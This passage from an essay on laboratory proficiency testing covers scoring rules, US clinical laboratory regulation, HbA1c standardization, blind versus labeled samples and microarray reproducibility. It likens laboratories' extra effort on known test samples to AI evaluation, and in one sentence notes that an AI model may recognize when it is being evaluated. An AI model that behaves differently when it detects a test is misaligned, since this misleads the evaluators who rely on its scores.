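The reference value has its own uncertainty, 1.05/√10 or about 0.33 mg/kg. Thompson and colleagues want the square of this uncertainty to be at most a tenth of σ_p². In this round it is 0.084 of σ_p², just under the limit. If the laboratories' spread equals σ_p, the ratio is one divided by the number of laboratories, so a round needs at least ten. With fewer, the organizer should label the scores provisional or, if the ratio exceeds a ceiling fixed in advance (at most 0.5), issue none. ISO 13528 offers a modified score that adds the reference value's uncertainty to the denominator. Thompson and colleagues reject it because the scores would look normal even when the reference value was poor.

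### Where the target should come from

The fourth column of the table shows the problem with letting participants' own results set the standard. J's error inflated the standard deviation to 1.81, so J scored only 2.4 and A looked fine. No laboratory in a group of ten can score beyond 3 by this method, because a result can be at most (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the average, which is 2.85 for ten laboratories.

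The robust standard deviation would catch J, giving it a score of 4.3. But if all ten laboratories became twice as inaccurate, the robust spread would also double and every score would stay the same. Under such a rule, about 95% of participants look acceptable in every round, whether or not any of them is good enough for its customers. A laboratory also can't compare its scores over time, because the spread used to calculate them changes from round to round. ISO nevertheless lists data from the same round among the possible sources of a target.

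Thompson and colleagues recommend that the scheme's advisory committee, which includes analysts, users of the results and a statistician, set the target in advance according to what the results are for. The best level of error minimizes the cost of the analysis plus the expected cost of wrong decisions. Halving the error roughly quadruples the cost of the work, so extra precision is worthwhile only where mistakes are expensive. A dealer in scrap gold needs to know the gold content to better than one part in a thousand. An inspector checking whether soil has more than 200 parts per million of copper doesn't care whether the figure is 20 or 22.

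When laboratories serve customers with very different needs, no single target fits them all. Thompson and colleagues recommend that the organizer then publish the reference value without scores, or mark any scores as informal. Each laboratory can agree on a tolerance with its own customer and use it to calculate its own score.

### When the majority is wrong

Besides using a better method or certified material, an organizer can take the reference value from a few expert laboratories, or add a known amount of a substance to a material that contains none. Each option has drawbacks. Certified material is expensive and participants may recognize it, while metal added to flour is often easier to extract than metal the wheat absorbed as it grew. Most schemes therefore use the participants' consensus. Thompson and colleagues report that it usually comes very close to independent reference values,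 and participants accept it readily because no laboratory has a higher status than the others.

The consensus value is wrong if most participants share a bias, as three institutes with the same supplier would in a kilogram comparison. The few laboratories that had corrected a fault in the common method would then get the worst scores. They can send the organizer their evidence, and the organizer can check it against its record of the methods everyone used.

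A more common problem is that the results form two clusters. In one round, 65 laboratories reported a concentration just after the scheme had changed the chemical form they were to report it in. The robust mean was 95.8 parts per million, but the robust standard deviation was 14.6, nearly twice the target. The organizer must investigate any standard deviation above 1.2 times the target. A smoothed plot showed peaks at 78.6 and 101.5. Their ratio, 1.29, was close to the 1.35 ratio of the two forms' masses, so the organizer concluded that the lower group was still reporting the old form and used 101.5 as the reference value. The laboratories in the lower group might have measured accurately but reported a different measurand. If nobody had been able to explain the two peaks, the protocol would have required the organizer to abandon scoring for that round.

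### Scores that use the laboratory's own uncertainty

A z-score ignores what a laboratory says about its own accuracy. The zeta score takes this into account, by replacing the target with the standard uncertainties u of the result and the reference value:

ζ = (x − x_ref) / √(u²(x) + u²(x_ref))

ISO also defines the E_n number, which uses expanded uncertainties U instead:

E_n = (x − x_ref) / √(U²(x) + U²(x_ref))

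For zeta, the cut-offs are again 2 and 3. For E_n, the cut-off is 1, because the denominator already includes the margin of roughly 95%. E_n suits calibration laboratories, which report an uncertainty with each result. It is essentially the degree of equivalence from key comparisons expressed as a single number. The Canadian and German kilograms of 2021 would have failed against each other, with an E_n of about 1.4.

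Suppose that A in the soya round claims a standard uncertainty of 0.5 mg/kg and J claims 3. A gets a zeta of −4.4, so its claimed uncertainty is almost certainly too small. J gets 1.5 because it claimed a large uncertainty, though a result that uncertain may be useless to a customer. The z-scores rank the two the other way, with A at −2.3 and J at +3.9. (The formulas assume that the reference value is independent of the laboratory's result, which is only roughly true when the laboratory helped to set it.) Thompson and colleagues advise organizers against routinely issuing zeta scores, because an organizer can't judge whether a claimed uncertainty meets the customer's needs. Laboratories can easily calculate their own.

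### Testing a method instead of the laboratories

Horwitz (1995), in *Protocol for the design, conduct and interpretation of method-performance studies*, set out chemistry's international rules for collaborative studies, in which every laboratory follows the same written procedure. The statistical model comes from another standard, ISO 5725:

result = overall mean + laboratory effect + random error

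This is the formula from the water example with the overall mean in place of the true value, since the study can't detect a bias in the method itself unless the organizer knows what the sample contains.

Suppose five laboratories each measure the fat in the same breakfast cereal twice, in grams per kilogram:

| Laboratory | First result | Second result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 48 | 47 |
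| 2 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 52 |
| 3 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 51 |
| 4 | 49 | 51 | 50 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The squared differences between each laboratory's two results add up to 10, and dividing by twice the number of laboratories gives a repeatability variance of s_r² = 1. The variance of the five averages is 3.5. Part of that is scatter within laboratories, since an average of two readings still has a variance of s_r²/2, so the between-laboratory variance is s_L² = 3.5 − 0.5 = 3. The reproducibility variance is s_R² = 3 + 1 = 4. The repeatability standard deviation is 1 g/kg and the reproducibility standard deviation is 2 g/kg, a ratio typical of food analysis. AI evaluators who each ran a benchmark twice could use the same arithmetic.

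Two results from different laboratories should differ by less than the reproducibility limit 95% of the time. The limit is 2.8 × s_R, because the difference between two independent results has a standard deviation of √2 × s_R, and 1.96 × √2 ≈ 2.8. For the cereal it is 5.6 g/kg, so if a seller's laboratory finds 48 g/kg and a buyer's finds 52, the difference is no reason to think either made a mistake. Averaging more repeat readings within each laboratory could lower the limit only to a little under 5 g/kg.

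In 2006, such a study typically cost about €30,000 per method and required at least five different materials. Organizers can sometimes estimate a method's reproducibility more cheaply from several years of proficiency tests, if enough participants used the same procedure.

### Horwitz's curve

William Horwitz, a chemist at the US Food and Drug Administration, collected the results of thousands of collaborative studies, mostly of food. He found that the relative standard deviation between laboratories depends on the concentration and hardly at all on the substance, the material or the technique. If C is the concentration as a fraction of the total mass, then

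RSD(%) = 2^(1 − 0.5 log₁₀ C)

The spread doubles each time the concentration falls a hundredfold. It is 2% for a pure substance, 4% at one part per hundred, 16% at one part per million and about 45% at one part per billion.

According to the Royal Society of Chemistry's *The amazing Horwitz function* (2004), more than 4,000 results from trials up to 1996 follow the Horwitz curve closely on average, though individual trials scatter widely around it. A typical trial has 10 to 20 participants, so its estimate of the relative standard deviation could easily be off by 30%, which accounts for about half of the scatter. Measurements of trace elements in a few micrograms of volcanic glass, a very different task from food analysis, also fell near the curve.

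Early data from FAPAS gave a similar curve with a wider spread, because participants chose their own methods. The Society describes the loss of precision as slight, but it grows as concentrations fall. The formula fitted to the FAPAS data gives a spread of 5% at a concentration of one in a hundred, compared with 4% on the earlier curve, and 25% at one part per million, compared with 16%. Letting participants choose their methods seems to reduce agreement a good deal where it is already poor.

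To benchmark a method, chemists divide a study's reproducibility standard deviation by the curve's value and call the result the HorRat. A method with a HorRat well above 1 needs improvement or rejection. For the cereal, the curve gives 1.57 g/kg, so the HorRat is about 1.3. Some proficiency schemes also take their target standard deviation from the curve. For copper at 10 mg/kg, the curve gives about 1.13 mg/kg, almost exactly the target in the soya example.

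The curve fits badly at very low concentrations. *Recent trends in inter-laboratory precision at ppb and sub-ppb concentrations* (Thompson, 2000) found that recent trials below 100 parts per billion had consistently smaller spreads than the curve implied, and that a constant relative standard deviation described them better. The Royal Society of Chemistry puts the constant at 20 to 25% below about ten parts per billion, since a method with a larger spread would hardly give useful numbers. A laboratory whose result is 60% too high at one part per billion would get a satisfactory z-score of 1.3 with a target from the curve, but 2.7 with a target of 22%. Thompson proposed modifying the curve at the low end and still using it, with caution, as a guide to fitness for purpose.

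A more basic objection is that nobody has derived the curve from first principles. It describes what laboratories have achieved, so a scheme that adopts it as a target treats their past performance as good enough. This looks like the mistake of grading participants by their own spread, made over a longer period. Thompson (1999), in *A natural history of analytical methods*, replied that methods evolve to meet users' requirements, so the curve reflects the accuracy users need. That would explain why trials from the 1920s lie on the same curve as trials from the 1990s despite enormous advances in instruments. Laboratories may have used the better instruments to work faster and more cheaply once their accuracy satisfied customers.

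Thompson's argument is plausible for established trades such as food analysis, where buyers and regulators have had decades to complain, but weak for a new kind of measurement whose users have not yet discovered how errors harm them. A defense of the HorRat published by CIPAC, the international council for pesticide analysis, cites its acceptance by IUPAC, European standards bodies and the Codex Alimentarius, which sets international food standards. That acceptance shows the HorRat is useful as a common convention, but it doesn't answer the objection. IUPAC's *Horwitz equation* defines the curve only as an empirical relationship that gives the standard deviation to expect for typical measurements.

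### Whether taking part makes laboratories better

Because a bad score does not show what went wrong, Thompson and colleagues suggest that the laboratory first look for errors in weighing and calculation, then analyze the sample again. If the problem persists, they suggest analyzing leftover samples from earlier rounds. If the laboratory measured many elements at once and all the results were low, it probably weighed the sample wrongly or made another mistake that affected the whole procedure. If only one result was wrong, the likely cause is the calibration for that element. Proficiency testing can help only laboratories that follow up in this way and already have validated methods and routine quality control.

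Thompson and colleagues call existing schemes "extremely effective", but they give only weak evidence that the schemes improve laboratories. They knew of only one reliable study of how often to hold rounds, in which a scheme went from three rounds a year to six with no significant effect on participants' performance. If feedback steadily improved laboratories, one would expect doubling it to help at least a little. Three rounds may already have been enough for these participants, though, and the result comes from a single scheme. They also cite a study that linked good scores to effective quality control inside the laboratory. That fits the view that daily checks are the main reason laboratories perform well, but well-run laboratories might simply do well at both.

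The flat trend in Horwitz's data is weak evidence about whether regular scoring helps ordinary laboratories, because organizers of collaborative studies choose laboratories they expect to be competent and give them a fixed procedure.

An organizer could measure improvement by keeping the target fixed and following the same laboratories from their first round onward, since average scores would rise if weak laboratories dropped out. Even then, scores might rise only because analysts had learned to take extra care with test samples. Samples disguised as a customer's order would reveal whether routine work had improved too, but organizers send them only occasionally.

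## Proficiency testing of clinical laboratories under US law

US law requires medical laboratories that perform tests of moderate or high complexity to take part in proficiency testing, and a laboratory that keeps failing can lose the right to perform a test. Laboratories that perform only the simplest tests are exempt. The requirement grew out of voluntary surveys. In 1947 two Pennsylvania physicians, William Belk and F. William Sunderman, published a survey in which they sent prepared samples to 59 hospital laboratories and asked for common measurements such as glucose and protein. Unsatisfactory results outnumbered satisfactory ones.

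Sunderman went on to mail samples to laboratories regularly, and the College of American Pathologists, a professional body, started its own surveys. One-off surveys followed, including *The accuracy of certain common chemical determinations* (Snavely and Golden, 1951) and *A study of the accuracy and precision of clinical chemistry determinations* (Tonks, 1963), which covered 170 Canadian laboratories. The National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, found that the surveys differed too much in timing, sample size and substances covered for anyone to pool their data. In January 1971 the federal health department therefore commissioned the Bureau to run a national survey.

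A 1967 law had already brought some laboratories under federal licensing, with proficiency testing as a condition. When the National Bureau of Standards analyzed the first two years of results, it found no meaningful change in the overall accuracy of either licensed or volunteer laboratories. Two years may be too short for a change to show, but doubling the number of rounds in the chemistry scheme also had no clear effect on performance.

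The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) extended federal oversight to nearly every laboratory that tests patient samples. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which run the main public health insurance programs, enforce the law and can both stop paying a laboratory and suspend its certificate.

### Five samples, three times a year

CMS approves programs, such as the College's, that send samples to laboratories, and each laboratory enrolls in one. For most measurements, current federal regulations (eCFR) require a program to hold at least three testing events a year and send at least five samples each time. The samples must cover the range of values that a laboratory would see in patients.

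The program marks a result as acceptable if it falls within a fixed distance of the reference value. To pass, a laboratory needs at least 80% acceptable results for each analyte (the substance it is measuring). A laboratory that misses the deadline scores zero. eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty* calls one failed event "unsatisfactory". Two failures in a row, or two in any three consecutive events, are "unsuccessful" performance. After any failure, the laboratory must train its staff, correct the problem, and keep records of both for two years. A few tests have a stricter standard. CMS requires 100% accuracy for ABO blood groups, for example, because a wrong answer could kill someone.

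An unsuccessful laboratory faces sanctions, but the first time, CMS may order training or technical help instead. It cannot do this if patients are in immediate danger, the laboratory has not shown that it is fixing the problem, or its compliance record is poor. If CMS suspends the certificate for a test, the suspension lasts at least six months, and the laboratory must then pass two events in a row before CMS will consider reinstating it, according to the eCFR.

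Under the 80% rule, a laboratory can make a fair number of mistakes and still pass. If it gets 5% of its results wrong, and its errors are independent, it fails about 2% of events. If it gets 20% wrong, it fails about 26% of events, but has only a 17% chance of failing two of the year's three events and becoming "unsuccessful". In practice errors are often not independent, because a badly calibrated instrument shifts all five results in the same direction. The rule is therefore better at detecting a large persistent bias than occasional blunders.

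The scoring also depends on where the reference value comes from. According to CMS's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing* (2024), a memo to state inspectors, a program can use the mean of all participants after removing outliers, or the value from a reference method. If no reference method is available, it can use the mean of a peer group of laboratories with similar instruments or chemicals. A laboratory scored against its peer group can get a perfect score even if every machine of its type reads 10% too high.

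### Tighter limits from 2025

CMS set the original limits in 1992, and instruments have since become more accurate. In July 2022 it published a revision that added 29 analytes, removed five and tightened many of the limits. The rule took effect on 11 July 2024, and the new limits began to apply to laboratories on 1 January 2025, according to the pathologist Jonathan Genzen. The table compares some of the older limits, from the superseded text at FindLaw, with the current ones in eCFR. Where the table gives two figures, the more generous one applies.

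| Analyte | Old limit | Current limit |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | ±10% or ±6 mg/dL | ±8% or ±6 mg/dL |
| Creatinine (kidney function) | ±15% or ±0.3 mg/dL | ±10% or ±0.2 mg/dL |
| Potassium | ±0.5 mmol/L | ±0.3 mmol/L |
| HDL cholesterol | ±30% | ±20% or ±6 mg/dL |
| Sodium | ±4 mmol/L | ±4 mmol/L |
| Hemoglobin A1c | none | ±8% |

The limit for hemoglobin at two large programs fell from ±7% to ±4%, according to ACHC's *CMS Changes to Proficiency Testing* (2024). CMS keeps fixed amounts next to some percentages because, at low concentrations, a percentage can be stricter than the technology can achieve or doctors need. For creatinine, the fixed amount applies below 2 mg/dL, so a laboratory that reports 1.0 mg/dL for a sample containing 0.8 mg/dL passes despite a 25% error.

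Before finalizing the limits, the agencies asked the programs to try them on real results from past events. The Federal Register's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022) warns that the limits are only for scoring proficiency tests. A laboratory that wants to establish the accuracy of its own method must do so separately.

Hemoglobin A1c (HbA1c) is among the new analytes. It is hemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells, with glucose attached, and laboratories report it as a percentage of all hemoglobin. Since red cells live for about four months, it reflects a patient's average blood sugar over the past two or three months. The threshold for diagnosing diabetes is 6.5%. For a sample of exactly 6.5%, any result from 6.0% to 7.0% is within the federal limit.

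The College of American Pathologists has kept its stricter limit of ±6% for the laboratories it accredits, as Genzen explains. The College's data suggest that even this limit is not very demanding. The relative standard deviation across all laboratories is now about 2.6%, so if the results had no overall bias, about 98% of them should fall within ±6%, and only about one in 500 should fall outside the federal limit of ±8%. In a 2026 survey, between 96.8% and 98.8% of results fell within ±6%, depending on the sample.

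### How HbA1c results came to agree

HbA1c tests could not have met such limits in the early 1990s. The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, published in 1993, established that HbA1c indicates the risk of complications such as eye and kidney damage. Little and Rohlfing recount that doctors then had targets but could not easily use them, because results from different methods and laboratories were not comparable. A patient could appear to meet the target at one laboratory and miss it at another.

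Part of the trouble was that laboratories measured different things. Some reported HbA1c, some reported HbA1, which includes several other modified forms of hemoglobin, and some reported total glycated hemoglobin. The rest of the trouble was that manufacturers had no common standard for calibration.

The National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program (NGSP), which began in 1996, chose the trial's method as the standard. A network of reference laboratories keeps its methods calibrated to the trial's. Manufacturers compare their instruments with a network laboratory and seek certification. The College of American Pathologists' survey then checks whether ordinary laboratories get the right answer with those instruments. In one 2021 survey, nine reference laboratories each measured every sample three times on each of two days, and the mean of their results became the reference value (*2021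 Hemoglobin A1c Results*, 2021).

An international federation of clinical chemists later developed a more specific method than the one used in the trial. It gives about 5.3% for blood that the NGSP network puts at 7%. The network had good reason to keep the trial's scale, because researchers had measured the risk of complications on that scale. Doctors would have learned less from a more accurate number until someone had worked out the conversion. The developers of an AI benchmark might face a similar choice if evidence about real-world harm were tied to an old way of scoring.

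In a talk hosted by the diagnostics company QuidelOrtho, Little described the change as one "from chaos in 1993 to the present order". She has worked on the standardization herself, but the College's data do show steady improvement in later years. The relative standard deviation across all methods fell from between 3.9% and 4.2% in the first survey of 2010, with about 2,570 laboratories, to between 2.5% and 2.7% in the second survey of 2026, with about 2,530 (Rohlfing, 2026, *College of American Pathologists (CAP) GH5 Survey Data*). Most of that gain came before 2017, with little further change since 2022, and all of it came before the federal limit applied. Little says that the College tightened its own limits as the NGSP tightened its certification criteria, so manufacturers and laboratories were under pressure at the same time, and the two effects can't be separated in the data.

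Methods still differ. The table shows the average result for five of the 25 methods in the 2026 survey, on two of the samples.

| Method | Laboratories | Sample with reference value 6.34% | Sample with reference value 9.71% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosoh G8 | 205 | 6.55 | 10.18 |
| Roche cobas c500 series | 536 | 6.36 | 9.68 |
| Abbott Alinity ci series | 310 | 6.35 | 9.76 |
| Siemens Dimension Vista | 32 | 6.21 | 9.39 |
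| Vitros systems | 190 | 6.17 | 9.49 |

A patient whose blood matched the first sample would, on average, be over the line for diabetes at a laboratory with a Tosoh G8 and under it at the others. (Doctors usually repeat the test before making a diagnosis, but a second test on the same machine would carry the same bias.)

In the survey's 9.71% sample, differences between the methods' averages account for about half of the total variance, and differences among laboratories using the same method account for the other half. The 205 laboratories using a Tosoh G8, about 8% of the total, contribute more than half of the between-method variance. Correcting that instrument's calibration would therefore reduce the overall spread more than much greater care at hundreds of laboratories would. An organizer can find this out only by recording which method each participant used. A comparison of AI evaluators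 would likewise need to record each one's harness and settings.

Those Tosoh results also show how grading laboratories against their peer group's average can hide a bias that the group shares. The instrument's average is 4.8% above the reference value, and the laboratories that use it agree closely with one another. If the program had graded them against their own average, nearly all would have passed easily. If it graded them against the reference value, roughly a fifth would be expected to fail on this sample with a limit of ±6%, and fewer than one in 50 with a limit of ±8%.

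Rohlfing cautions laboratories against relying on a method's certification alone. A manufacturer obtains certification at its own site under the best conditions, with one instrument and one batch of chemicals, whereas the survey covers many instruments and batches in ordinary use. A certified method can therefore still produce widely scattered results in practice.

### When the sample does not behave like blood

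The College can compare HbA1c methods directly because it sends out pooled whole blood from healthy and diabetic people. Many proficiency samples are more heavily processed. Fresh blood spoils and is hard to obtain in large amounts at the desired concentrations, so manufacturers may freeze-dry it, add preservatives or spike it with the substance being measured. These changes can affect one method's results but not another's.

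A sample is commutable if the relationship between two methods' results is the same for that sample as for patients' samples. Suppose methods M and N both correctly read 7.0% on a patient's blood. On a test sample with the same true value, M reads 7.0%, but a preservative makes N read 7.8%. Laboratories using N miss the reference value by 11% and fail, although their patients have been getting correct results. If the manufacturer of N then lowers its calibration by 0.8 points to pass the test, N will report 6.2% for a patient whose true value is 7.0%.

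An organizer can check whether a processed sample is commutable for two methods by running it and a few dozen patients' samples through both and plotting the pairs of results. The processed sample is commutable for those methods if its point lies within the scatter of the patients' points. The check is expensive because it has to be repeated for every pair of methods and each new kind of material. Comparing laboratories within peer groups is a cheaper way around the problem. A distortion that affects everyone in the group equally cancels out, but so does any real bias in the method.

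The HbA1c surveys ran into this difficulty before standardization. In 1989 the College switched to a material that it thought would suit all the available methods, and began grouping results by the form of hemoglobin each laboratory measured. According to *Interlaboratory comparison of glycohemoglobin results*, the spread between laboratories then fell for some methods, and the differences between types of method came closer to those found with fresh blood under controlled conditions. Because the College changed several things at once, it is hard to say how much the new material contributed, but the closer match with fresh blood suggests that the old material had been distorting the comparison. The remaining differences were still very large, but they were more likely to be real.

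The same problem could arise with an AI model if evaluators received a special version of it, such as one without its usual safeguards. If that version responded to some harnesses differently than the public version does, evaluators might get different results on it even if their results on the public version would match.

### Borrowed answers

A good proficiency result is weak evidence about patient testing if the laboratory gives the sample special treatment. The rules therefore require staff to test it along with the regular workload, by the routine method and the same number of times as a patient's sample. The analyst and the laboratory's director must both attest to this in writing. Laboratories, even two sites of one company, may not discuss results with each other before the deadline. CustomsMobile's *Condition* reproduces these rules and the ban on sending a proficiency sample to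 another laboratory. CMS can revoke a laboratory's certificate for at least a year for breaking that ban.

Regulators have enforced the ban on sending proficiency testing samples to other laboratories. The federal health department revoked Thyroid Specialty Laboratory's certificate for a year because the laboratory had sent its samples elsewhere, and the laboratory also lost its Medicare payments (HHS 1997). In 1995, after inspectors from Utah's health department visited another laboratory, federal officials accused it of sending samples from two testing rounds to a hospital.

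Laboratories can also violate the ban without intending to cheat. Many routinely send certain patient samples to a second laboratory for confirmation, so treating a proficiency sample the same way could break the law. Under the statute, as quoted in a 2021 HHS decision, "no proficiency testing samples shall be referred to another laboratory for analysis", so a laboratory has to stop at the point where it would normally send the sample on.

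In 2012, Ohio State University's medical center reported that it had inadvertently referred some samples. CMS then announced that it would revoke the laboratory's certificate, according to The Dark Report (2012), a trade newsletter. The threat to such a prominent institution was highly unusual, and it gave other laboratories a reason not to report their own mistakes. Later that year, Congress changed the law so that CMS may, but no longer must, revoke a certificate for an intentional referral.

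CMS then sorted violations into three categories. In one, the laboratory could have used another's results to check or change its own before reporting. Unless this is a repeat offense, CMS suspends or limits the certificate for less than a year and requires staff training, according to G2 Intelligence's *CMS Divides PT Sanctions into 3 Categories, Limits Reach of Ban*. A referral that follows the laboratory's written procedure for patient samples counts as improper but not intentional. However, if the procedure is to send every HIV-positive sample for confirmation, and someone sends only one of two positive proficiency testing samples, the laboratory may still face revocation, according to CAP Today's *PT referral rules bring regulatory relief for labs*.

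Inspectors can find a referral in shipping records or in the second laboratory's files. Extra care inside a laboratory leaves far less evidence. An analyst who recalibrates the instrument just before running the test samples, or gives them to the most experienced colleague, breaks the rules but may leave no trace. Inspectors then have to rely on the honesty of the people who signed the statement.

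### Disguising the samples

One way to measure the effect of special treatment is to send laboratories the same material twice, once as a labeled proficiency sample and once disguised as a patient's. Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001) did this in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, with up to 72 batches of blood and up to 42 certified laboratories. They scored both sets of results against the federal limit at the time, ±4 micrograms per deciliter or ±10%, whichever was greater.

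The laboratories got 4.5% of the labeled samples wrong and 17.7% of the disguised ones. If errors were independent, a laboratory with these error rates would fail about one testing event in 54 with labeled samples and more than one in five with disguised ones. In the first phase of the study, 13 of 22 laboratories had a statistically significant difference between their results on the two kinds of sample. Seven of the 22 passed on the labeled samples but scored below 80% on the disguised ones. Two of those seven had discrepancies large enough for Parsons and colleagues to recommend a closer look.

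Parsons and colleagues concluded that about 60% of laboratories make special efforts on open samples, but that in most cases the differences are clinically insignificant and would not change a laboratory's overall result. This fits the 15 laboratories whose verdict stayed the same, but it is less reassuring about the other seven, nearly a third of the group, which a regulator relying on open tests would have considered sound. The old limit was also looser than the current one of ±2 micrograms per deciliter or ±10%, so some differences that did not matter in 2001 could make a laboratory fail today.

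Special effort may not explain the whole gap. A disguised sample goes through ordinary labeling and data entry, where someone may mix up two tubes or mistype a result, and staff may check these steps more carefully for a known test. Either way, the blind figure is closer to how laboratories perform on patient samples. The study covers only lead, and samples for lead testing are unusually easy to contaminate, so the gap could be much smaller for a largely automated test such as HbA1c.

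In these trials, only the staff could notice that a blood sample was a test, whereas an AI model may itself recognize an evaluation.

### The case for open testing

Disguised samples would be difficult to use on a national scale. The College's HbA1c survey alone sends about 2,500 laboratories 15 samples a year, or nearly 38,000 containers. Each disguised sample would need an invented patient, a request form and a clinic that normally uses that laboratory and agrees to take part. Hospitals would be harder still, because every patient there has a record and a bed. Someone would also have to pay for the test and keep the invented result out of real patients' files. Regulators could manage a small program, and the Environmental Protection Agency published a pilot study of double-blind testing for lead laboratories in its *National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001).

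Open testing also has educational value. When a laboratory knows which samples were the test, it can look up its results after the deadline, rerun any leftover sample and compare itself with others that use the same instrument. In a commentary, Rohlfing advises laboratories to avoid methods with a large spread or a consistent bias, and a laboratory could hardly identify such methods from its own results alone.

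A failed open test is also informative, because a laboratory that gets the wrong answer when it knows regulators are watching is unlikely to do better in its routine work. A pass is weaker evidence, since it shows what the laboratory can do when it makes an extra effort. A score that an AI evaluator gets through heavy elicitation has the same limitation.

Parsons and colleagues suggest occasional blind testing as a deterrent. A regulator would learn little about any one laboratory from a handful of disguised samples. With five a year, a laboratory that gets 17.7% of its routine results wrong would have a 62% chance of making at least one error, and a laboratory that gets 4.5% wrong would have a 21% chance. Disguised samples would be much more useful spread over many laboratories. A regulator who sent 500, each to a different laboratory, could estimate the national error rate to within about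 three percentage points and compare it with the rate in open tests. The comparison would show roughly how far to trust the open scores, without disguising all 38,000 containers.

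## Gene-expression microarrays tested across laboratories

Microarrays measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. They came into wide use in the mid-1990s, but by 2003 their results seemed not to be reproducible. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews microarray data from drug companies, organized a comparison across laboratories to find out why.

A cell that uses a gene first copies it into messenger RNA, so the amount of a gene's RNA indicates how active the gene is. A microarray is a small chip with tens of thousands of probes, which are strands of DNA that each match part of one gene. A laboratory extracts the RNA from a sample, labels it with a dye and washes it over the chip. RNA from each gene sticks to the matching probes, and a scanner measures how brightly each probe glows. Because the brightness also depends on the chemicals and the scanner, researchers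 usually compare two samples, such as treated and untreated cells. The ratio of a gene's two readings is its fold change. Most studies produce a list of the genes whose activity seems to differ between the samples.

### Four genes in common

In *Evaluation of gene expression measurements from commercial microarray platforms*, Tan, Downey and colleagues (2003) measured identical RNA on three platforms (manufacturers' systems of chips and chemicals). The RNA came from pancreatic cells, some in serum-rich medium and some 24 hours after the serum was removed. Of the 2,009 genes the platforms had in common, 185 changed significantly on at least one platform, but only four did on all three.

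*The balance of reproducibility, sensitivity, and specificity* (Shi, Jones and colleagues, 2008) describes other early studies with equally discouraging results. Two groups looking for genes specific to stem cells ran similar experiments on the same platform. Each found about 200 genes, and six were on both lists. A study of neurotoxicity tested the same RNA on two platforms and produced lists of 138 and 425 genes, with 11 in common.

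When FDA staff reanalyzed data that companies had submitted, they found that "even the slightest change in the statistical methods" could lead to substantially different results, according to Xu, Thakkar and colleagues (2016) in *The FDA’s Experience with Emerging Genomics Technologies*.

In *Cross-platform comparability of microarray technology* (2005), Shi, Tong and colleagues, most of them FDA scientists, then reanalyzed Tan's data and found two causes of disagreement other than chip design. One was poor repeatability, since a gene list that changes between runs on one platform is unlikely to match a list from another. Tan's group had run the same RNA three times on each platform. When the FDA team picked the 100 genes with the largest changes from each run, two Affymetrix runs shared only 13 genes on average, compared with 62 for Agilent and 76 for Amersham. Other researchers had obtained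 more consistent results with Affymetrix chips, so the experimental procedure was probably at fault.

The other cause was the choice of statistic. Tan's group had emphasized p-values from a t-test, which divides the difference between two samples by an estimate of the scatter among repeats. The FDA team ranked the genes in two other ways, by fold change alone and by SAM, a method that adds a constant to each gene's estimated scatter so that a gene can't rank highly just because its few readings happened to fall close together. The team also tried discarding the dimmer half of the genes on each platform, which left 537 that were reasonably bright on all three. The table shows how many genes all three platforms had in common when the team took the top 100 from each.

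| Ranking rule | All 2,009 genes | 537 brighter genes |
|---|---|---|
| p-value | 6 | 19 |
| Fold change | 14 | 39 |
| SAM | 20 | 34 |

Chance alone would put fewer than one gene on all three lists in either column. With only three repeats, some genes will have nearly identical readings by luck, and ranking by p-value moves them to the top. The gene with the most significant increase on the Affymetrix platform is an example. The increases in its three repeats were all about 12% and so close together that its p-value was 0.00008. On the other two platforms, its activity fell by 7% and rose by 3%, and it ranked 1,621st and 1,785th of the 2,009 genes.

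The reanalysis also had a weakness, because it tried six combinations of rules on old data and some were bound to give more overlap than others. Even the best combination gave only 39 shared genes out of 172. Shi and colleagues concluded that the field needed calibrated RNA samples and new reference data.

### Two kinds of RNA and fifteen test sites

The FDA started the MicroArray Quality Control (MAQC) project in 2005. According to the *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Toxicogenomics Integrated with Environmental Sciences*, more than 130 scientists from 51 organizations took part in its first phase. They published the main results in 2006.

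The organizers chose two commercial RNA samples, a blend from human cell lines (sample A) and RNA from human brain tissue (sample B). They mixed A and B in proportions of 3:1 to make sample C and 1:3 to make sample D. For each of five main platforms, three laboratories measured every sample five times, using 300 chips in total, of which 293 passed quality control. All five platforms covered a common set of 12,091 genes. The three laboratories that shared a platform followed the same procedures, so the project amounted to five small, parallel studies of the kind chemists call collaborative studies.

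Nobody knew the true amount of any gene's RNA, so the project needed a substitute for a reference value. One laboratory measured about 1,000 genes with TaqMan, a well-established method that tests each gene individually. *Evaluation of DNA microarray results with quantitative gene expression platforms* (Canales, Luo and colleagues, 2006) compared the microarrays with TaqMan and two other quantitative methods.

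The mixtures provided another check, because a gene's level in C should lie a quarter of the way from its level in A to its level in B. Chen, Hsueh and colleagues (2007), in *Reproducibility of microarray data*, found that between 88% and more than 99% of genes, depending on the platform, came within a factor of 1.41 of the predicted reading. Their model of the chips implies, however, that the check cannot detect stray glow that adds the same amount to every reading. Suppose a gene's true level is 100 in A and 400 in B, and stray glow adds 100 to each reading. The scanner reads 200 and 500, so a fourfold change looks like a 2.5-fold one. The true level in C is 175 and the reading is 275, exactly a quarter of the way from 200 to 500. The gene passes the check with the wrong fold change, and only an independent method such as TaqMan could reveal the error.

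Chen and colleagues also found that, on a given platform, 71% to more than 99% of genes had significantly different brightness at different sites, but the pattern across the four samples differed between sites for only 1% to 18% of genes. If a site's scanner reads 20% too bright, it raises every sample by the same factor, so the ratios between samples are still correct. Similarly, an AI evaluator's constant bias may leave its ranking of models unchanged.

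Platforms agreed less well than sites. The median correlation between two platforms' brightness readings was about 0.7. For the fold change between A and B it was 0.85, but Chen and colleagues warn that this figure overstates the agreement. Fold changes in these data range from below 0.001 to above 1,000, and over that range two platforms can correlate well and still disagree badly about particular genes. For 30% of genes, the pattern across the four samples was inconsistent between platforms.

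### The ranking rule mattered more than the chip

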